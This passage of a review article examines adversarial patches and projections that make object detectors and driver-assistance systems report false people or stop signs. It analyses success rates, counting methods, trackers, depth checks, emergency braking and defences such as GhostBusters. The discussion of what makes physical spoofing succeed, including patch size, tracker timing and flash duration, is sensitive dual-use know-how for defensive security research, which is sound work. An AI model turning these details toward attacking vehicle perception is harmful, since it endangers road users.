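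*MAGIC* does not establish that people would see abstract art, because Xing and colleagues report no test with human viewers. Another language model scored how natural each patch looked, and it was instructed to consider the patch's position and size, not whether it resembled a stop sign. All of the published results are for stop signs, so they don't show whether the program can produce a false person. Sato and colleagues eventually covered 15 classes, from cars and dogs to carrots, but not people.

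### Can people guess a network's label?

If networks and people rely on some of the same features, people should be able to guess the label of an image made only to trigger a network. In *Shared Visual Abstractions*, the artist White (2019) found that they could. White's program composes simple ink prints to get a high score from six image classifiers. It can vary only the position, thickness and colour of the strokes, so it cannot use static or other fine detail.

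A photograph of one print, made to be classified as a tick, got a very high "tick" score from all 13 classifiers that White tested, including seven that were not used to make the print. One of those seven gave it a higher score than it gave any of the 50 photographs of real ticks in the standard test set. White then showed twelve students four pairs of prints and asked them to label each pair "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" or "starfish". All twelve students labeled every pair correctly.

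White also made a print from classifiers trained on photographs of human eyes. When he submitted it to Google's commercial image-labelling service, the labels included "Face", "Eye" and "Eyebrow". This print is the closest of White's to a false person. But the service labels the whole picture, while a detector would also have to draw a box around the print and give it a high enough score as a person.

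Zhou and Firestone (2019) made a much broader claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In their eight experiments, people could choose a network's label over the alternatives offered, even for images that others had called totally unrecognisable. In two of them, people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images by Nguyen and colleagues, and about 90% of participants did better than chance.

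Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the network about once in 48 trials. Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this measure. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

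A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at chance or below.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels. The network labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". That label is easy to guess if the other options are unrelated to the image, but harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". In their first experiment, people chose from four labels for each of ten images, so they would match the network 25% of the time by chance. They matched it 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when the alternatives shared visible features with the image.

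People's performance also depended on the choice of images. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images to fool two classifiers, and people's guesses about them were at chance. They also tested 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed, and people did slightly worse than chance when the alternatives looked similar. People therefore can't necessarily interpret an image that works on many networks.

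The same criticism applies to White's survey, because chickens, tripods, cabbages and starfish have little in common visually, but not to his finding that the tick print worked on all 13 classifiers. White's program could draw only broad strokes, which may be why people find his prints easier to interpret than static.

Some evidence suggests that people respond slightly to image changes designed to fool networks. Dujmović and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for about 70 milliseconds. People were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the researchers had subtly altered the picture so that networks would label it a dog. People's accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points, while networks misclassified the altered pictures with high confidence.

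None of these experiments tested how a passer-by would interpret a patch. A passer-by has no list of labels to choose from, so even the tests with random alternatives probably overstate how often someone would look at a patch and think of a person. A lower rate would help an attacker who wants to avoid attention.

### Outline, body parts, texture and context

A patch that looks partly human may trigger a detector because of its outline, because it contains recognisable body parts, because its texture resembles skin or clothing, or because of where it hangs. Comparing patches with photographs of people cannot separate these causes, since a photograph has nearly all of them at once. An experimenter has to keep one and remove the others:

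- A silhouette keeps the outline and removes everything inside it. If a detector reports a black cut-out of a standing figure as a person, the outline alone is enough.
- Shuffling a photograph of a person keeps the texture and, if the pieces are large enough, the body parts, but destroys the outline. Comparing large pieces with small ones would help to separate the effect of parts from that of texture.
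- A texture swap fills a human outline with, say, brick, and the outline of some other object with skin and clothing. Whichever of the two the detector reports as a person more often shows whether outline or texture counts for more.
- Pasting one patch into many scenes at the same size keeps the patch constant and changes only the context.

Each test needs the intact photograph and a plain control patch of the same size for comparison. Even then, a negative result can be ambiguous. Silhouettes and shuffled tiles look unlike any training photograph, and a detector may miss them for that reason rather than because they lack the right feature. Shuffling also adds sharp edges where the tiles meet.

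The experiments described so far include only rough versions of these tests for person detectors. The Cubist paintings come closest to a shuffling test, but they change texture and colour as well as the arrangement of the body. Chen and colleagues published no detector results for their shuffled tiles. The vertical structures that Checkerboards reported as people suggest that a tall, narrow outline can be enough for an older detector.

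For other classes, the DeepFloyd IF results suggest that the answer depends on the object. Prompting for a different shape reduced detection of fire hydrants from 96% to 52%, while prompting for a different pattern reduced it only to 88%. For horses, changing the shape left detection at 90%, but changing the pattern reduced it to 52%. Results for pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 differed in the same direction. This may be because all hydrants have much the same outline, whereas a horse's outline changes with its pose. A person's outline also changes with pose, but clothing varies far more than a horse's coat, so we can't infer much about people from either result. The comparison is also imprecise, because a prompt may change more than the feature it names, or fail to change it at all. All five detectors can report people, so the experiment could be repeated with "person" in the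 prompt.

Xing and colleagues directly tested the effect of context, using stop-sign pictures that Sato and colleagues had released. They pasted the same pictures into three street scenes at the same position and size. YOLOv5 reported one picture as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene and missed it in another. The pictures generally worked better on a plain black background than in a street, so the surroundings weakened false detections more often than they supported them.

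They then tried nine positions and four sizes. Confidence stayed fairly steady across positions for large patches but varied widely for small ones. If this is also true of people, the attacker's choice of position matters most when the patch is small in the image, as a distant pedestrian would be.

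## How is success measured, and how well do the patches work?

The success rate of a creation patch depends on how researchers count false detections. When the detector reports a box near a patch, the cause may be the patch or a real object beside it. Braunegg and colleagues state their counting rules for the 1,011 *APRICOT* photographs, which makes their results easier to check than most.

### Which detections count

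Braunegg and colleagues gave each of their 20 photographers three patches, chosen at random, to photograph in at least five public places. This produced between 10 and 42 photographs of each patch, with a median of 15. They drew a box around the patch in every photograph, ran the three detectors, and attributed a detection to the patch if it met three conditions:

- Its confidence is above 0.30. This excludes weak candidates that the detector would not normally report.
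- Its IoU with the patch's box is at least 0.10. This excludes detections elsewhere in the scene, such as a real car across the street, and boxes that cover only a speck of the patch.
- It is no more than twice as large as the patch's box. This excludes larger objects that the patch overlaps, such as the bench it is sitting on.

The success rate is the percentage of photographs in which the detector reports at least one person who is not there, so a photograph with five false boxes counts the same as a photograph with one.

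Suppose the patch's box is 200 pixels square, an area of 40,000 pixels. A reported box of 60 by 60 pixels inside it has an IoU of 0.09, which is too low to count, but a box of 70 by 70 pixels has an IoU of 0.12 and counts. The box around a bench, at 400 by 300 pixels and containing the whole patch, has an IoU of 0.33, so only the size limit excludes it. Braunegg and colleagues set the IoU threshold so low because a patch sometimes triggers many small, overlapping boxes. Raising the threshold to 0.50 lowered the success rates only slightly, since most of the small boxes came with a larger one.

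These rules were necessary because nobody had labelled the ordinary objects in the photographs. They can still count a real object as a success by mistake. A box the same size as the patch's box reaches an IoU of 0.10 if it covers about 18% of the patch, so a distant passer-by partly behind the patch could count as a success.

For patches that target people, the size limit may cause the opposite error. A detector that mistook the ten-inch disc for the face or chest of a standing figure might draw a box around the whole figure. That box would be many times larger than the disc, so the rules would discard the kind of false detection an attacker wants.

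### Digital and printed success rates

Before printing the patches, Braunegg and colleagues pasted each one into 15 COCO photographs at random angles, covering 5 to 25% of the image. The table gives the success rate (%) in this digital test and in the photographs of printed patches, pooled across all ten target classes.

| Patch made for | Label counted | On Faster R-CNN | On SSD | On RetinaNet |
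|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Intended class | 50 / 17 | 4 / 0 | 37 / 5 |
| SSD | Intended class | 8 / 14 | 23 / 6 | 7 / 4 |
| RetinaNet | Intended class | 14 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 39 / 3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Any class | 89 / 43 | 64 / 15 | 84 / 34 |
| SSD | Any class | 71 / 39 | 70 / 20 | 67 / 30 |
| RetinaNet | Any class | 72 / 33 | 62 / 15 | 78 / 29 |

In the white-box tests, which try each patch on the detector it was made for, targeted success fell from 50% with digital patches to 17% with printed ones on Faster R-CNN, from 23% to 6% on SSD and from 39% to 3% on RetinaNet. Braunegg and colleagues conclude that fooling detectors in the real world is challenging. The printed patches were also much smaller in the image, so printing and photography may not explain the whole drop. The patch covers less than 10% of the picture in 333 of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, compared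 with only a third of the digital images.

Among these small patches, the printed ones succeeded 15% of the time on Faster R-CNN, compared with 7% for the digital ones. We can estimate the effect of size by weighting the digital success rates for small, medium and large patches according to how common each size is in the photographs. This gives an expected rate of about 9% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for SSD and 8% for RetinaNet. The actual rates were 17%, 6% and 3%, so the difference in size could explain the whole fall for Faster R-CNN and SSD and most of it for RetinaNet. The estimate is rough because the size bands are broad and the backgrounds differed, but it suggests that making the poster bigger would help an attacker more than printing it better.

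White-box access helped printed patches less than digital ones. On RetinaNet, the printed patches made for that detector did slightly worse than those made for the other two. The printed SSD patches produced the intended class more often on Faster R-CNN (14%) than on SSD itself (6%).

The untargeted rates are much higher, but they may be weak evidence that optimisation works. Faster R-CNN reported some object at 43% of the printed patches made for it, and at 39% and 33% of those made for SSD and RetinaNet. Much of its response must therefore come from something the patches share. That could be an optimised pattern that transfers between detectors, or the bright colours and crisp outline of a piece of card. Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph an unoptimised card in the same places, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

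### Size, angle and outline

Larger patches worked better. SSD reported the intended class for 1% of its own patches covering less than 10% of the photograph, 41% of those covering 10 to 20%, and 67% of those covering more than 20%. The last two figures come from only 22 and 12 photographs.

Some of the figures for Faster R-CNN rest on even fewer photographs. The success rate is 100% for both medium-sized and large patches, but there were only nine photographs of medium-sized patches and two of large ones. A patch that works half the time would succeed in both of two photographs a quarter of the time. Nine successes out of nine is stronger evidence, but a patch with a true success rate of 66% would still achieve that about once in 40 attempts. Photographs of the same patch in the same place are also not independent trials. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian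 Detection Models*, which is about hiding people, reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, which is a better basis for comparing conditions.

The viewing angle made little difference within the range that most photographers chose. Braunegg and colleagues had three annotators judge the angle in each photograph and used the most common answer. Faster R-CNN reported the intended class for 21% of the patches made for it when they were seen almost head-on, and 16% when they were seen from 5 to 45 degrees to one side. For each of the other two detectors, the rates for these two ranges differed by at most about one percentage point on the patches made for it. The simulation used to make the patches had not included slanted views.

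A patch's shape influenced which wrong label detectors gave it. In the digital test, they often reported round patches as doughnuts and square ones as kites. In the photographs, they reported round patches mostly as kites and umbrellas, and sometimes as frisbees, sports balls or doughnuts. They tended to report square ones as televisions, handbags, books and kites. Braunegg and colleagues suspect that kites were common because kites, like the patches, are brightly coloured.

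They also think targeted success was harder to achieve because the patch's outline didn't match the target's. If so, a tall, narrow patch might work better for a standing person than a disc or a square. But the outline had no consistent effect on targeted success. Round patches did better than square ones on Faster R-CNN (23% compared with 12%), while square ones did better on SSD (10% compared with 1%).

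### The missing rate for people

The published tables pool all ten classes, and only six of the 60 patches target people, so none of these figures is a success rate for false people. Given only the pooled rate, the rate for people could be almost anything. A rate of 17% in 344 photographs is about 58 successes. If a tenth of the photographs, about 34, show patches that target people, those patches could have succeeded every time or never.

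The photographs are public, so someone could run the detectors again and count only the person patches. The result would be imprecise because, with a median of 15 photographs per patch, there are probably only about 30 photographs of person patches for each detector. A rate of 17% would mean about five successes. Searches of later work found no published success rate for a printed patch that creates a false person. The other physical tests with published rates mostly involve stop signs.

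### Stop signs on walls and beside roads

In the creation experiment of Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 reported false stop signs in 25% to 79% of video frames, but the experiment used several copies of the sticker at once. One published frame shows four, and YOLOv2 reported all of them as stop signs. Extra copies raise the chance that the detector reports at least one. If it reported each of four stickers 25% of the time, independently of the others, it would report at least one in 68% of frames. In practice, stickers on the same wall tend to succeed or fail together, so the gain would be smaller.

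Eykholt and colleagues found that their creation attack was more sensitive than their hiding attack to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement. They attribute this to having simulated fewer conditions when they made the sticker. Their low confidence threshold of 0.1 helped the creation attack.

Zhao and colleagues tested a single stop-sign poster from a moving car. The centre of the poster contained a pattern for short distances, and the whole poster formed another for long distances. They mounted it on a stick beside a straight road, started the car 25 metres away and filmed through the windscreen. YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in 63% of frames at 6 km/h and 76% at 30 km/h. When they placed the poster at the corner of a crossroads and turned left past it, the figures were 81% and 78%. This test is more demanding than one with a camera within ten feet of a wall, although the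 poster was much larger than an *APRICOT* patch.

Zhao and colleagues also ran other detectors on their outdoor videos, with a threshold of 0.5. Faster R-CNN reported a stop sign in 48.2% of frames, R-FCN in 47.4%, Mask R-CNN in 56.2% and SSD in 8.4%. SSD's rate was this low even though they tested it only on footage from within about 12.5 metres. Hiding a real sign from Mask R-CNN outdoors worked in only 9% of frames. They suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes the signs hard to hide and easy to fake. If so, part of the 56.2% reflects the detector's tendency to report stop signs. Testing an ordinary red poster in the same place would have helped to show how large that part is.

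### A patch that works only when the image is blurred

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes patches designed to have no effect on a detector until an attacker blurs the camera's image with ultrasound. Many cameras use motion sensors to keep the picture steady. Sound at the right frequency makes these sensors register false movement, and the camera blurs the picture by correcting for it. Zhu and colleagues optimised each patch so that the detector would report the target class when the image was blurred in a particular direction, and nothing at the patch when the image was sharp.

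The researchers first pasted patches of 48 by 48 pixels into driving photographs and simulated the blur. An attempt succeeded only if the detector reported the intended class in the blurred image, in a box whose IoU with the patch was at least 0.5, and did not report it in the sharp image. Averaged over eight classes, the creation attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on Faster R-CNN, 95.7% on YOLOv3 and 89.0% on YOLOv5. Cars were the easiest class to create. People were the hardest to hide, but the paper gives no success rate for creating them.

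This definition of success includes a control, because the sharp and blurred images contain the same patch in the same place. A detector that reports any colourful square as a car would do so in both images, and so would not count as fooled. None of the *APRICOT* results has this control. The control is still incomplete, because the blur itself could cause a false detection. Ruling that out would require testing an unoptimised patch under the same blur.

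For the road tests, Zhu and colleagues printed a stop-sign patch on a board 60 centimetres square and drove a small autonomous vehicle towards it at 5 km/h, from about 15 metres away to within one or two metres. A smartphone on the front of the vehicle recorded about 300 frames per run. They reported the success rate in the best 50, 100 or 150 consecutive frames. These rates averaged 100%, 96.0% and 86.4% when each patch was tested on the detector it was made for, and 85.3%, 71.8% and 64.2% on other detectors.

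These averages combine very different results for different detectors. In the best 150 frames, the patch made for Faster R-CNN succeeded 64.0% of the time on that detector and 20.0% on YOLOv5. The patch made for YOLOv3 succeeded 92.7% of the time on Faster R-CNN, more often than Faster R-CNN's own patch. In tests at different speeds and on different road surfaces, the creation patches rarely triggered without the ultrasound, with average rates of 1.1% and 2.2%.

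Selecting the best frames makes any attack look more successful. If a video has 300 frames and the attack works in 86.4% of the best 150, it may have worked in only 43% of the whole video. An attack that works in only 50 consecutive frames of that video scores 100% on the shortest measure, although it fails in the other five-sixths.

The table lists the results of the physical tests. The tests used different patch sizes, distances, confidence thresholds and counting methods, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the attacks.

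| Test | Target class | Detector | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stop sign | YOLOv2 | Several stickers indoors, within ten feet | 25–79% of frames |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stop sign | YOLOv3 | One poster beside a road, from a moving car | 63–81% of frames |
| Braunegg and colleagues | Ten classes pooled | Faster R-CNN, SSD, RetinaNet | One patch in varied public places | 3–17% of photographs |
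| Zhu and colleagues | Stop sign | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 | One board, from a slow vehicle, with ultrasound | 64–100% of the best 150 frames |

### Why average precision can conceal false people

Papers on person detectors often measure an attack by how much it lowers average precision, which suits hiding attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, for example, compares defences against hiding attacks by average precision on the person class, and covers attacks that create objects only in an appendix.

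To calculate average precision, a program sorts all detections by confidence and works down the list, computing precision and recall at each step for the detections so far. A false detection therefore lowers the score only if it ranks above a correct one.

Suppose a set of photographs contains 100 real people, and the detector finds all of them with scores above 0.9. A patch then adds 100 false people with scores of 0.6. Average precision is calculated by going through the detections from highest score to lowest. Recall reaches 100% before the first false person appears, so average precision stays at 1. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, half of the people the detector reports do not exist. If the false people scored above 0.95 and the real ones between 0.9 and 0.95, average precision would drop to 0.5 by the usual method of calculation, although the detector would report the same boxes at that threshold.

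Average precision for the person class is also undefined on photographs without people, because there are no real people to find. False people are easiest to count in those photographs. In photographs with people, a fall in average precision may mean that the patch created false people, hid real ones or did both.

Wu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their hiding experiments by reporting success rates as well as average precision. They counted an attack as a success if the detector drew no box on the person, a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. A creation test needs a similar direct count of false people.

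### What a sound test would include

The simplest way to count false people is to photograph patches in places that the experimenter has checked are free of people, posters and mannequins. Every "person" box is then a false positive, whatever its size or position, so *APRICOT*'s overlap and size rules are unnecessary. The experimenter can also count boxes far from the patch, because comparison with a control will show whether they would have appeared anyway.

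The control should be a patch of the same size in the same position, photographed moments before or after the optimised one. Useful controls include a plain sheet, a shuffled copy of the optimised patch and a photograph of a person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* used blank paper as the control in a hiding test, with the same car, camera and pedestrian, but could not exactly match the weather, light and position. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, also on hiding, displayed patches on a flat screen to make the test repeatable. A screen lets researchers swap a patch for its control without moving anything, but it does not test how well the patch prints.

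The number of photographs needed depends on how rare false detections of people are. If a detector reports a person in 6% of control photographs and 10% of patch photographs, an experimenter needs about 720 of each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 2% and 20%, about 45 of each are enough. Both figures assume independent photographs, so ten pictures of one wall should not count as ten scenes. Photographing the patch and the control in matched pairs can reduce the number needed.

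Results should cover only the person class and give both the share of images with a false person and the average number of false people per image. If one patch produces five false people in each of 10 photographs out of 100, and another produces one in each of 50, both average 0.5 per image. The second would set off an alarm five times as often, while the first would cause larger errors in a system that counts crowds.

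Creation results should be reported at more than one confidence threshold, but neither Eykholt and colleagues nor Braunegg and colleagues did this. Plotting the number of false people against the threshold would let readers look up the result for the threshold their own system uses. To compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, an experimenter could set each threshold so that the detector finds, for example, 90% of real people in a separate set of photographs. Wu and colleagues did something similar for most of their detectors, choosing the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall on ordinary COCO photographs.

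The test also needs detectors that played no part in making or choosing the patch. If an experimenter makes twenty patches and keeps the one that works best on the test detector, that detector is no longer unseen. Results for each pair of patch and detector are more useful than an average because they can vary widely. The transferred *TPatch* results, for example, range from 20.0% to 92.7%. None of the four physical tests in the table includes a transformer detector, and the newest model in them is YOLOv5.

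Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 900 frames from one approach are closer to one trial than to 900. An experimenter should repeat the approach many times and report the results for each run. The share of frames with a false person is a useful measure, and so is the duration of the longest unbroken false detection. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* measured the equivalent for patches that hide people, the longest time the detector missed the pedestrian.

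How long a false detection has to last depends on the system that receives it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that many of the commercial sign-reading systems it examined keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. In such systems, a brief false detection can matter as much as a long one, and the paper argues that hiding a real sign from the complete system is at least as hard as making it report a false one. In the simulations of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, by contrast, the car sometimes failed to stop even when the detector had reported many false stop signs.

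## What happens in a system that acts on a false person detection?

A false person detection does harm only if something acts on it, for example by braking or raising an alarm. In a typical self-driving car, the detector passes its bounding boxes to a tracker, which links them across video frames. The car may compare the tracked objects with radar or another depth sensor before a planner chooses its path and speed. Any of these stages can filter out the false detection.

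### How trackers drop brief detections

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual tracker in self-driving cars. It stores a position and velocity for each object and predicts where the object's box will be in the next frame. If a new box overlaps a prediction closely enough, the tracker adds it to that object's track. Otherwise, it starts a new track, but only after the detector has reported the object in several consecutive frames, which removes most brief or inconsistent detections. The tracker keeps an existing track for a while without new boxes, so that it does not lose a real pedestrian whenever the detector misses them. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds to start a track and two seconds to delete one, which are 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

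Suppose a patch is in view for three seconds, or 90 frames, and each frame is an independent trial. If the patch works in 25% of frames, the chance of six successes in a row is under 2%. At 50%, the chance is about one half, and at 75%, six in a row is nearly certain. In real video, successes cluster, so a patch with a low success rate is more likely to start a track than it would be if frames were independent.

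Once the track exists, the tracker can keep the false person for two seconds after the last detection. A hiding attack has to work for much longer than a creation attack, because the tracker drops an object only after 60 missed frames. Even if the hiding attack succeeds in 98% of frames, the chance of 60 successes in a row is only 30%. These settings therefore favour creation over hiding, although Jia and colleagues say that directly creating a track for a fake object is highly difficult. A patch fixed to a wall also has the advantage that its boxes line up from frame to frame, like those of a real stationary object.

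Jia and colleagues' attack takes over the track of a real object instead of starting a new one. In one scenario, a patch on a parked car makes the detector replace the car's true box with one shifted slightly towards the road. The tracker treats the shift as movement and predicts that the car is pulling out. On 20 recorded driving clips, the attack needed to fool the detector for only two or three frames on average. The same method might make a pedestrian on the pavement appear to step into the road, but the scenarios in the paper involve vehicles.

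An attacker can also flood the tracker with false boxes. Wu, Chan and colleagues (*Adversarial Tracking*, 2026) did this in a driving simulator by making faint changes to whole images rather than using patches. They ran four trackers on the output of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. The standard accuracy score starts at 100% and subtracts the ratio of errors (missed objects, false objects and identity switches) to real objects. The worst score was −772.6%, or nearly nine errors for every real object.

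When Wu and colleagues applied the same changes to every frame, most of the false objects were birds on YOLOv3 and chairs on YOLOv4. They point out that driving systems mainly track vehicles and often filter out small, dense boxes like these. A false person would be more likely to pass a filter based on class, because driving systems have to detect pedestrians.

### Projected pedestrians

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested the advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) of a Tesla Model X. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove towards it with the cruise control set to 18 miles per hour. The car treated the picture as a real person and braked to 14 miles per hour, even though the car had radar and the picture had no depth.

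The Tesla had forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Nassi and colleagues think it probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on what the camera detects even if the other sensors detect nothing. Whatever the reason, the result shows that a car with other sensors won't necessarily use them to reject a false person.

They also tested the Mobileye 630, a camera and display that drivers add to an ordinary car. The device warns the driver but does not control the car (*MobilBye*, 2019). It issued false notifications in response to projected road signs. It also warns of imminent collisions with pedestrians, so a false person could presumably trigger that warning too.

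These projections were ordinary pictures, not optimised patterns. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) says that such phantoms exploit a model's "intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". The Tesla result therefore shows that a human shape alone can slow a commercial car. It does not show how often this happens or whether an optimised patch would work better, and the car's hardware is now several generations old. Printed pictures can also fool a detector. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), R-CNN reported people pictured on a billboard advertisement as pedestrians.

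Nassi and colleagues used stop signs to measure how long an image has to appear for the car to detect it. They projected the signs onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla, for one to 24 frames at a time. The car detected every sign that appeared for more than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. This is consistent with a rule that ignores brief detections, but the experiment does not show at which stage the car dropped them.

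They then inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second, and a Tesla with newer hardware stopped in the middle of the road. Accounts of the shortest effective flash differ. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarising a magazine article, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. The researchers' project page gives 0.125 seconds for the Tesla's response to the advertisement. On either account, a false detection lasting less than half a second can affect a car.

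### Checking context, surface, light and depth

To catch projected signs, Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, which uses only the camera image. It crops each detected road sign and its surroundings and passes different information to four small neural networks:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network receives the sign in full colour, and looks for unrealistic textures such as bricks or leaves showing through.
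- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network receives the movement of each part of the image between frames. As the car moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, but a flat projection shifts together with the surface behind it.

A fifth network combines the results. On a test set of 5,108 images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the projected signs at a setting that rejected no real ones. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to seven sign detectors reduced the attack's average success rate from about 90% to under 1%. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

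The researchers also tried eight white-box attacks on GhostBusters itself. The combined system was more accurate under attack than its individual networks, by more than 50% on average. An attacker has to fool several networks at once and cannot easily control how a projection appears to move as the car approaches.

These results are for road signs filmed at night and do not carry over directly to false person detections. Rejecting no real signs in a few thousand images does not rule out a small error rate, which would matter in a car that detects millions of objects. A printed patch gives off no light, and no bricks show through a smooth poster, so the light and surface networks might not catch it. The depth network is more promising because a person, unlike a road sign, is not flat. But it relies on the camera's movement, so it would not work in the same way with a fixed surveillance camera.

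### False obstacles in the planned path

Some cars estimate depth by comparing the images from two cameras, and attackers can fool this calculation too. In his doctoral thesis, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang (2022) optimised small round patches that made two stereo detectors, Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, report three-dimensional boxes around objects that did not exist. He pasted each patch into both images of a pair, with a sideways offset that a real object could produce. Zhang calls these false detections ghost objects but does not describe them as people.

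Zhang gave the detectors' output to a planner in 600 recorded street scenes. The planner looked for a path to a point 15 metres ahead, in the same lane or an adjacent one. He counted a scene as safe if the planner found a path and it did not lead to a collision. The table gives the percentage of safe scenes when the car was keeping its lane.

| Detector | No patch | Patch anywhere in the image | Patch placed ahead of the car |
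|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo R-CNN | 95.3 | 80.1 | 54.7 |
| DSGN | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

Most of the drop for Stereo R-CNN came from the planner failing to find a path, rather than from collisions. With the patch ahead of the car creating a false obstacle in the lane, the planner found a path in 57.5% of scenes, compared with 96.4% without a patch. Among the paths it found, the collision rate rose from 1.1% to 4.7%.

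The position of the false obstacle affected safety more than the detector's overall accuracy did. When Zhang placed patches at random, 90.1% of scenes with the patch outside the car's planned direction were safe, about the same as without an attack. Faint changes to the whole image cut DSGN's average precision on easy objects from 70.9% to 22.0% but barely affected safety. Zhang explains that these changes tended to create false obstacles at the roadside, where they did not obstruct the car.

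The planner handled each scene only once, so the experiment does not show what would happen as the car kept moving and the patch's appearance changed. The patches were also digital. Zhang attributes DSGN's resistance to a component that combines image features at several scales, which suggests the choice of detector can matter as much as the checks that follow it.

### Emergency braking and the second sensor

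A second sensor can prevent accidents when the camera is wrong, but the car has to use it differently when the camera reports a false person than when it misses an object. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied errors that make a car brake too little. They ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, in a simulator and added errors of 10 to 38 metres directly to its estimate of the distance to the car ahead, rather than showing it patches.

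Without safety measures, every simulation with this error ended in an accident. Automatic emergency braking prevented all of the accidents when it used an independent distance sensor, but only 19.17% of them when it used OpenPilot's corrupted distance estimate. The independent sensor could trigger the brakes because it detected when a real car was closer than OpenPilot estimated.

When the detector reports a false person, the second sensor would have to stop the car from braking. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle is less likely to hit a real pedestrian, but it will also brake for a false one. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, it can ignore the false person but may fail to brake for a real pedestrian whom one sensor misses. Chen and colleagues' 100% prevention rate does not apply to false objects because they did not test any.

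One braking rule, written for a vehicle ahead, suggests how a car might respond if it trusted the false detection. The rule divides the distance to the obstacle by the speed of approach and compares the result with thresholds that increase with the car's speed. Applied to a false person standing in the road, it would make a car travelling at 50 km/h begin braking at 90% of full force about 51 metres away, and at full force about 20 metres away.

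Chen and colleagues gave emergency braking priority over the driver, so a driver who could see that the road was empty could not cancel the braking. They note that harsh braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision in congested traffic. None of these experiments measured how often a false person detection would lead to such a collision.

### A simulated car that stopped for false stop signs

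Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested whether false stop signs could stop a car in a simulation where the car's reactions changed what its camera saw next. Their camellia patch was too small to stop the car when one pedestrian wore it, so they split it across two pedestrians' T-shirts and positioned the pair so that the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint. The car stopped in five of ten runs when the pair walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, but never when they stood still.

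The number of false detections does not explain this difference. The driving program reported stop signs about 26 times per run when the pedestrians stood still and 22 times when they walked. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that walking kept the patch in view for longer, so the car slowed down before it reached the junction.

The controls suggest that optimisation may have contributed little. The car stopped in three of ten runs with an ordinary picture of the flower on the T-shirts, and in one of ten with plain T-shirts. Ten runs are too few to reliably distinguish the patch's five stops from three, or even from one. The ordinary flower also produced about as many false stop-sign reports as the patch. By contrast, on YOLOv5, the detector the researchers had optimised the patch for, the patch succeeded in 32.57% of test images and the ordinary flower succeeded in 0.66%.

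The researchers considered 27 driving programs and chose the only one that reliably stopped for stop signs. The others may have learned to ignore stop signs because they were built for a competition that gives only a small penalty for running one. A car might respond more readily to a false pedestrian, since hitting a person is worse than missing a sign, but this would need to be tested separately.

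### Alarms and people counts

None of these experiments measured alarms, people counts or the workload of security staff, so the claim that false person detections would disrupt surveillance is supported only by argument. The closest evidence is about identity checks. *Ghost Attack* (2026) presents face-recognition systems with an image that appears in mid-air, and compares their weakness to that of the cars that reacted to projected pedestrians. Both kinds of system have trouble telling a flat image from a solid object.

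The number of alarms would depend on how the system groups detections. If it raises one alarm per track, a patch that works continuously might cause only one long alarm. A less reliable patch could cause many, because the track ends whenever detections stop for long enough, and the next detection starts a new one. Suppose a new track starts every five minutes and a guard takes 20 seconds to check each alarm. The patch would then cause 288 alarms a day and take up 96 minutes of the guard's time.

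A false detection could also inflate people counts. A system that counts the people in view would count one too many for as long as the detection lasts, while a system that counts arrivals would add one each time the detection starts a new track. A guard who looked at the video would probably see that it was only a poster. But if the guard then set the system to ignore that part of the image, the system might miss a real intruder there.

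## How can false person detections be prevented or caught?

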